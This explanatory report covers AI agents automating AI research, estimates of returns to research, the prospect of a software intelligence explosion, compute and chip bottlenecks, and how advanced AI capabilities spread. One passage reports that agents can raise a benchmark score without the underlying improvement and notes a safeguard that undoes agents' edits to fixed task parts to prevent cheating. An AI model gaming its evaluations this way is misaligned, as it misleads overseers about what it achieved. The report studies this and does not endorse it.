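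More elaborate teams of agents did not reliably do better. Sequential Search, which keeps one program and tries one change at a time, came second overall with both language models. AutoScientists, which coordinates several agents, came first with Opus 5 but second to last with Astra, where it used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average.

Many of the agents' ideas resembled recent research. To shrink the model, for instance, they applied one layer of the network eight times, with a separate learned strength for each pass, instead of storing eight different layers. Chen and colleagues point out that the details often differ from published methods. The language models may still have learned the underlying ideas from papers in their training data, so these ideas are weak evidence that agents can invent something new.

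The team then tested whether the gains would last in longer runs. They trained six of the winning programs for training time, data and updates for 60 minutes each instead of 10. After 30 minutes, all six were ahead of the original program, and the best had used 43 percent fewer tokens than the original needed to reach the same score. By 60 minutes, all six had fallen behind, with scores from 0.937 to 0.977 against the original's 0.930. This was at least partly because the searches had tuned the learning rate for short runs. In two of the programs that Chen and colleagues examined, the learning rate had dropped to zero or nearly zero before 30 minutes.

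The ideas carried over to longer training runs better than the programs did. The researchers gave a new search a library of the earlier discoveries and let it train models for an hour. It produced a model of the original size that scored 0.911, with a training loss 2.8 percent lower than the original's at the same number of FLOP. Agents can therefore find improvements that still work in a run six times as long, if they can rework them at that length.

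### Agents on unpublished research questions

Arena gave its agents a goal and a score. Researchers also have to decide which results would answer a question and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked the paper's researchers to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

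One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table differ from what a model was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, GPUs for experiments and full web access.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with only limited technical help from people. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers also thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

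But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for something weaker. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after 5. On the other question, the agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the method it had been looking for did not exist. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent.

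AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviewers to train better research agents, if the reviewers can tell good work from bad. The experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad.

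Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI system had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of the table-data test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, though that agent overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. Both models now have successors, which could do better.

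AI-written papers had passed peer review before. One met the standard for a conference workshop in 2025, and the company Intology reported that the main ACL conference on language research had accepted another. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only those that are accepted. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

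In its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported a much better result on an open problem in AI safety. The task was to train a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

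Having a clear score to raise probably explains much of the difference between this success and the two rejected papers, because agents can make hundreds of attempts and keep what works. On the NeurIPS questions, they had to judge whether an experiment was convincing, and they did so badly.

### The laboratories' own figures

Outsiders cannot see how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. *When AI builds itself* gives several of Anthropic's internal measures.

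| Measure | Result | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3x in May 2025, about 52x in April 2026 | Claude rewrites and times the code, which must pass fixed correctness checks |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Count of code added to the company's codebase |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8x the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Count of lines |
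| Output of research staff | About 4x | Median guess of 130 employees in March 2026, compared with having no AI |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judges each session |
| Better choice of next step than a researcher | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Claude judges 129 cases in which the researcher had gone off course |

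The 52x figure is the most striking, and it comes from an automatic test rather than anyone's opinion. But Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times as fast, so the code must start with a lot of room for improvement. By contrast, AlphaEvolve gained 23 percent on code that Google's experts had already tuned. The rise from 3x to 52x shows that Claude has become much better at this task, but Claude would not make a frontier developer's real training code run 52 times as fast.

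Most of the other measures probably overstate the gain in research. Anthropic concedes that counting lines rewards quantity over quality, and believes the true gain in March was lower than its employees guessed. The comparison of next steps covers only cases where the researcher had chosen poorly, so the 64 percent figure does not show that Claude usually has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

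Anthropic's estimate of its overall pace is much lower. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This estimate is also a judgement, but it covers the whole research process, including the parts that AI has not sped up.

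OpenAI has published less detail. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They note that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and tests, does not mention this.

### Why a fiftyfold gain can add less than a doubling

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains how these figures can all be true. If people speed up a share p of a process by a factor s and leave the rest as it was, the whole process speeds up by

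S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose optimising code took half the time in a research project, and Claude made that half 52 times as fast. The whole project would go only 1.96 times as fast. To make it 10 times as fast, Claude would have to do 92 percent of the work at that speed. These shares are hypothetical, because nobody has published a breakdown of how long each part of frontier research takes.

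Code review is one part of the work that has not kept up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't check code as quickly as Claude produces it. AI can help with review too. Anthropic found that its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website, leaving most of them for people to find.

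Agents can also raise a score without making the improvement it is meant to measure. Goldie and colleagues report that in one earlier set of tasks, agents that started from a complete program mostly just adjusted its settings. Before the final test, DiscoGen overwrites any changes an agent made to the fixed parts of a task, to prevent cheating. In frontier research, choosing the right score is part of the problem, since a developer wants a model that is more useful in general, not one that does well on a single benchmark.

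Small experiments use so little compute that agents can run hundreds of them, but they can fail to reveal the largest gains. A run of Arena's original program takes about 10^17 FLOP, roughly five billion times less than training Grok 4. The Chinchilla correction, for example, saved little compute in small runs, so an agent working at Arena's scale would have had little chance of noticing it.

Large experiments would reveal such gains, but agents cannot run them without chips. Testing a thousand ideas, each in a training run the size of DeepSeek's R1, would take 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as training Grok 4 took. A developer can do only a few runs of that size, so somebody has to choose which ideas to test. Better judgement would save the most compute here, but the agents in the NeurIPS test lacked it.

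Anthropic argues that agents may not need much originality. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Arena's combined program gives this view some support, since agents built it from many modest improvements. Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get results. If so, the pace of progress will depend more on the supply of chips once agents have taken over the coding.

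## Could AI improve itself faster and faster without more chips?

Suppose AI agents could do all the research at a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing. Better software would let the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones, and these would improve the software further. But the agents would find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement would take more work. If the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, progress keeps speeding up. Researchers call this self-sustaining acceleration, with the stock of chips and human researchers held fixed, a software intelligence explosion. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows down, though it can still be rapid for a while.

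### Returns to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this balance as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

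In general, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time taken, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
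| 1.07 | 1.91 | 0.96 | 8.2 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 months |

The threshold for an explosion is r = 1. Taken literally, the math implies that at any higher value software becomes infinitely efficient, after 3.4 months if r = 2 and after about 23 months if r = 1.07. Physical limits would pull r below 1 before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

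This calculation assumes that research labour grows in step with software and that researchers working in parallel don't duplicate each other's work. In practice, they duplicate some of it. If the measured r includes that duplication, the threshold stays at 1, but both acceleration and slowdown become milder.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They expect research to speed up sharply when AI takes it over, because the chips that train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They roughly guess that the time it takes software efficiency to double would fall from six months to one or two months. The speedup would be smaller if the first automated researchers needed a lot of computing time for each task.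 If each took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the past, when people did the research. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). For example, if software efficiency improves 3x a year and the number of researchers grows 2.4x, then

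r = ln 3 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.25

Several of the estimates below come from work at Epoch AI by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Ho and Parker Whitfill made two more in 2025. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made another. Tadepalli compares most of these estimates with his own.

| Basis | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
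| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition, with adjustments | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Data needed to learn games | Epoch AI | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

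Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The uncertainty is also greater than the table shows, because r depends on estimates of software progress that differ by more than a factor of ten. With research staff growing 2.4x a year, Ho's range of 2x to 50x for software progress gives values of r from 0.8 to 4.5, and his best guess of 10x gives 2.6.

The estimate of r depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Research and engineering staff across the sector has grown only about 23 percent a year, according to figures Tadepalli cites. If effort is measured by staff alone, software progress of 3x a year gives an r of about 5. If it also includes the compute companies use for experiments, effort grows about 3.2x a year and the same software progress gives an r of 0.96, which is below the threshold.

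Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 in 2025. They started from efficiency estimates like those in the table and raised them, perhaps by up to a factor of two each, for gains from post-training and for new capabilities that efficiency does not measure. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where compute is fixed, because all the data came from years when researchers had more compute every year. An explosion without more chips needs r to be above 1 in this fixed-compute case. The adjustments are judgements in round numbers.

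### Tadepalli's two conditions

The standard model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, the model counts this as a gain in efficiency.

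Two ceilings limit the total research output R:

R ≤ L + X and R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is human research labour, X is the AI labour the chips supply, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. σ measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, borrowing the value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

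Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, but the chips supply only as much AI labour as the human staff provides. The second ceiling is then 366 times what people could produce alone, but the first ceiling limits research output to twice what they could produce alone. Now suppose AI labour is unlimited but AI can do only half the tasks. People concentrate on the other half, and research output is at most 5.9 times what they could produce alone. If σ were zero, meaning that extra work on one task could not make up for too little on another, the limit would be twofold, as under Amdahl's law.

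Each kind of progress therefore has its own return to research. Both returns must be above 1 for an explosion, so the lower one determines whether progress speeds up in the long run. Without enough capability, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If efficiency is too low, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

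The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff at the leading laboratories. In natural-log terms these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is Tadepalli's pooled estimate of software progress, equal to 2.5x a year.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so he estimates the capability return from the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The formula is

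r_C = k · s · g / ((1 − σ) · 0.86)

Here g is the growth rate of the time horizon. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so g is 1.93 a year in log terms. The variable s is the share of that growth due to software, about 46 percent, and the rest came from more training compute. The variable k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. These values give a capability return of 3.45.

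The efficiency return is thus barely above the threshold, while the capability return appears to be far above it. But the capability figure is based on limited data. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k take a person more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. Fitting only the tasks that take at least an hour reduces k to 0.52, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4.

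METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring. The agents that tried to answer unpublished research questions handled long stretches of engineering but chose their approaches badly. If this kind of judgement stays difficult for AI no matter how long its time horizon becomes, the share of work that needs people will shrink more slowly than it does in the model.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. The results were:

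- Both returns were above 1, so AI progress kept accelerating, in 49 percent of draws.
- Only capability was sufficient in 37 percent.
- Only efficiency was sufficient in 7 percent.
- Neither was sufficient in the remaining 7 percent.

The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and the data behind those ranges are noisy and come from different periods, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A draw counts as an explosion even if the lower return is barely above 1, in which case the acceleration would be slow. The lower return exceeded 2.21 in only 2.5 percent of draws.

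A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws. The rate of efficiency progress affects the outcome more than any other input. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24 percent.

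The model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers. Tadepalli acknowledges that it leaves out the compute needed to train new models and run experiments. If research effort includes experiment compute, it grows at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return falls to 0.80. The model also leaves out some possibilities that could make an explosion stronger. It treats AI with much better research judgement than any person as only more efficient, and it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks.

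### Can researchers replace experiments?

If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how well more thought can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each possibility would mean once AI can fully replace human researchers:

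- If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an explosion needs only r > 1.
- If it is exactly 1, an explosion needs r > 1/(1 − γ), where γ is compute's share of research spending. At a share of two thirds, which Ho and Whitfill have used elsewhere, r would have to exceed 3.
- If it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause one.

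They tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests that compute can stand in for labour. The equation is

ln(K/H) = ε · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w their pay, p the price of compute and ε the elasticity. It gave 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

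Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even though compute became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

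Neither estimate is very reliable. They rest on 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also conflicts with a later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Both results could be biased if the true ratio changed over the years, though a constant error in the ratio would not affect them.

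The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson argue that better software lets experiments run on less computing power. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level. Whitfill and Wu point out that better software does not help if the experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model. It makes the experiment and the newest model more efficient by the same factor, so the same chips can still run only as many large experiments as before.

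Eth and Davidson also expect researchers to learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will scale is easier than finding out which of many new methods will scale best. In Auto-Research Arena, for instance, agents needed hour-long training runs to make what they had discovered in ten-minute runs work over an hour.

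Eth and Davidson's other replies are more persuasive. Abundant AI labour could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and compare the result with everything already known. Researchers could also move to work that needs less compute, such as better prompts, fine-tuning (short additional training of an existing model), and software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson also suggest that AI researchers might abandon machine learning for systems they design directly, though nothing so far shows that this would work. These changes would let researchers get more out of a fixed supply of compute, perhaps much more, but nobody has measured how much.

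Training time is another possible limit, since a frontier model can take months to train. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. With software 30 times as efficient, it could train for a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

### Methods that need larger training runs

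The largest measured software gains came from innovations such as the Transformer, which save more compute as training runs grow. If the company had a fixed number of chips, that source of progress would stop unless it gave more of them to a single run or trained for longer.

Past estimates of r may therefore be too high, because some of the gains they attribute to researchers came from larger training runs. Forethought calculates from the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers that progress at a constant scale is about half as fast. If that is right, the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 1.0. Even this slower progress comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, so progress would be far slower without another invention of that importance.

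The same evidence could support an explosion. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes a new set of methods useful or discoverable. If automated research began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, the AIs doing it might find many methods that nobody could have discovered at 10^27. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how much they could find. This is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the new set to be unusually rich.

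In his review for Epoch AI, Ho considers the two main corrections to estimates of r. Most estimates assume software progress of about 3x a year, and using his own figure of 10x would roughly double them. Accounting for how much that progress depends on training compute lowers them again. Because he expects strong compute limits, Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before writing the review, but he still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 percent.

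His argument is weaker for gains from data. AI systems might improve quickly by building better practice environments for reinforcement learning, which may not require larger training runs. Nobody knows how far this could go with a fixed number of chips.

### How strong the feedback is today

Tadepalli's conditions concern where present trends would eventually lead. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask in their September 2026 paper whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. In their model it is the product of three quantities, and progress accelerates on its own if

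r · a · b > 1

As before, r is the return to research. The value of a is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent, and b is the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent. The standard example assumes that research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the product of a and b is 1. The product can be far lower while people still do much of the research.

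The economists measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that the feedback would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, roughly 60 percent of what is required.

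The true figure may be lower, since Anthropic believes its staff overestimated how much AI increased their output. But the economists see signs that the gain per point is rising. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then stop, because Amdahl's law applies to training too. If AI improves only some of the steps, the others soon account for most of the compute. Many of the clearest successes of AI agents so far have come from speeding up particular pieces of code, because a computer can easily check whether code runs faster.

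Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms but improve much less at work that is hard to score or has little data. AI research could then accelerate while the economy changed much more slowly, so even a software intelligence explosion would not guarantee transformative AI.

### Feedback through chips

If software alone cannot keep progress accelerating, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving or producing chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. Its estimates assume that AI does all the work in a loop and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

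| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce enough new chips | 65% | 75% |
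| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have direct access to their own data and working methods. Chip research is more varied, depends on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and needs physical tests. Chip production requires robots that can do everything from mining raw materials to running a factory, and robotics has advanced slowly.

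The percentages are judgements. The 50 percent for software comes largely from the estimates of r discussed above, including 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden, so its closeness to Tadepalli's 49 percent is not independent support. Past returns were higher for hardware: each doubling of research effort on chips produced roughly five doublings of price-performance. That effort included physical equipment and experiments as well as researchers' work, so AI labour alone would achieve less. For production, the argument is simply that twice as many robots can build twice as much, as long as raw materials do not run short.

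Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, a loop that also includes better chips could be strong enough, because software and chip gains multiply the supply of AI labour. Suppose that doubling cumulative research raises software efficiency 2^0.8-fold and chip performance 2^0.5-fold. Neither gain would sustain an acceleration alone, since that requires at least doubling the supply of AI labour, but together they would raise it 2^1.3-fold, or about 2.5 times. Better chips would also allow larger training runs, which would help with methods that are useful only at large scale.

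However, the benefits would arrive much later. Davidson and colleagues say a factory can begin making a new design within weeks, but they estimate that producing as many chips as already exist takes about a year. Faster design would also shorten only part of a chip's two-to-three-year cycle.

Conventional chips could also stop improving early in the loop. Davidson and colleagues guess that better chip technology could raise effective compute about a millionfold before reaching physical limits. Conventional processors can become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023, so with a fixed supply of electricity, most of that gain would have to come from other kinds of hardware. The chip-production loop could get around this limit by making more chips of the existing kind, but it would need new factories and power plants.

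## Which route concentrates advanced AI in few hands, and which spreads it?

More efficient chips or software let small developers afford capabilities that used to be too expensive for them, and let the largest developer achieve greater ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect.

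Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But by 2023 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than most developers could afford.

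### How long a smaller developer takes to catch up

Suppose a developer has one hundredth of the leader's training compute and the same methods. It can match the leader's present model once software has cut the compute requirement a hundredfold. If software cuts the requirement by a factor of g each year, this takes

t = ln 100 / ln g

years. The table uses the standard estimate of 3x a year, Anson Ho's best guess of 10x, and 60x, the top of MIRI's range for catch-up progress.

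| Yearly software gain | Time to match the leader's present model with fixed compute | Leader's compute advantage by then, if its compute grows 5x a year | Time to match if the smaller developer's compute also grows 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 85,000x | 1.7 years |
| 10x | 2.0 years | 2,500x | 1.2 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 610x | 0.8 years |

A smaller developer whose compute stays fixed matches today's best model within a few years, but by then the leader is much further ahead. If the smaller developer's compute grows as fast as the leader's, it stays 10 to 20 months behind.

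These times assume that both developers learn of every improvement. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy cut the gain that reaches the smaller developer from 3x a year to 2x, that developer would take 6.6 years to match today's best model instead of 4.2. Secrets still spread when employees change companies, information leaks, or other researchers have the same idea.

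Methods that save more compute in larger runs also favour the leader. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their experiments with LSTMs and Transformers that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones. From their fitted lines, they estimate that a developer with a hundred times the compute gained about six times as much from switching to Transformers. At the rates Forethought derived from the same experiments, a hundredfold saving in compute takes 3.9 years at the frontier and 7.2 years at a small, constant scale, though both figures extrapolate from very small models. Filtering the training data has the opposite effect because it helps small runs most.

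### When a lead stops mattering

A smaller developer doesn't need to match the leader if its model is good enough for the job. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has made little practical difference. Once the leader has little room left to improve on a task, others can catch up.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that this will happen to language models in general. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending every year. Both benefit from better chips and software. The gap between their losses is

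ΔL = K · C₀^(−κ) · [(s·h)^(−κt) − (s·h·v)^(−κt)]

where C₀ is the training compute both start with and t is the number of years since then. The yearly gains are s for software, h for chip price-performance and v for the leader's spending. K and κ come from the scaling law, as before. With the paper's values (s = 2.8, h = 1.4, v = 3.57 and κ = 0.155), the formula gives these results:

| Years | Small developer's reducible error (start = 100) | Leader's reducible error | Difference | Ratio |
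|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 50 | 26 | 24 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.7 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 52 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, but the ratio keeps growing. The leader couldn't keep this up for 20 years, because by then a single training run would cost over $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. With the lower exponent Kaplan's team found, the difference would peak after nine or ten years.

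Whether the leader's advantage disappears therefore depends on how one measures it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper that shares several authors with the earlier one, turn this into a general rule. They call a measure of performance P "meek" if

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t grows, for all b > a > 1

This means the gap eventually closes even though one developer's compute always grows faster. Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100 percent, is meek. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, provided its growth is reasonably regular. Fogelson and colleagues call all other measures "mighty".

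For example, suppose a model gets each step of a job wrong 1 percent of the time, and a better model 0.1 percent of the time. Few users would notice the difference on a single step. But if any mistake ruins the job, the weaker model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and the better one has an even chance of finishing 693. A programmer who checks the work after every step could use either model, but a programmer who wants to hand over a month's work would pay a lot for the better one.

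A tiny advantage can also be worth a lot in direct competition. The fastest trading program gets the trade, and the best bid wins the whole contract, even if the runner-up was close.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the best models at any price. But when they grouped open models by number of parameters, the gap stayed constant or grew. They also assume that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text does not contain, and they leave open whether their conclusion holds for models trained this way.

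### How much secret methods have mattered

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure the value of developers' own methods. They compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and divided the differences among four causes: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model.

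Progress shared across developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. Differences between developers were much larger. For the same score, Microsoft's and Nvidia's models needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers' models did, while DeepSeek's needed a little under half. Even after adjustment for developer and release date, efficiency varied 41-fold between the main developers' better and worse models.

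Compute mattered most at the frontier, accounting for 77 percent of the top model's performance in the first period and 88 percent in the last. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay in the lead without better access to compute, and that secret methods mainly help developers build small, cheap models.

The frontier result probably overstates the role of compute. It uses an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists. The team repeated the analysis without the closed models whose compute estimates came from that outside source, and compute was still the dominant factor. But the analysis also left out reasoning models, and much of their ability comes from new methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues used a broader set of benchmarks and attributed about half of the improvement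 at the frontier to software.

Small models are efficient partly because some are made from larger ones. Among the main developers, the training compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by compressing a larger model, so the figure leaves out the compute used to train that larger model, as with DistilBERT.

### Cheaper chips and control of chips

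Cheaper chips spread capability only if many people can buy them. If every buyer pays the same price, a price cut increases each buyer's compute by the same proportion, and more people can afford a useful amount. But companies that design their own chips pay less than outside customers and can use new designs first.

Governments also restrict chip sales. If price-performance rises 49 percent a year, a buyer limited to three-year-old chips pays 3.3 times as much per operation. Software progress makes up for that in 13 months at 3x a year, or in six months at 10x a year. But the newest chips keep improving too, so the buyer stays behind by the same number of months while the restriction lasts.

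A company or country that controls most of the chips can keep rivals out more directly, but its control weakens as software improves. A rival left with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have is about two years late if software improves 3x a year, but only seven months late if it improves 60x. Fogelson and colleagues therefore argue that export controls only delay capabilities for which some level is good enough, as long as the restricted country's chips and software keep improving. For capabilities with no such level, the controls can preserve a gap.

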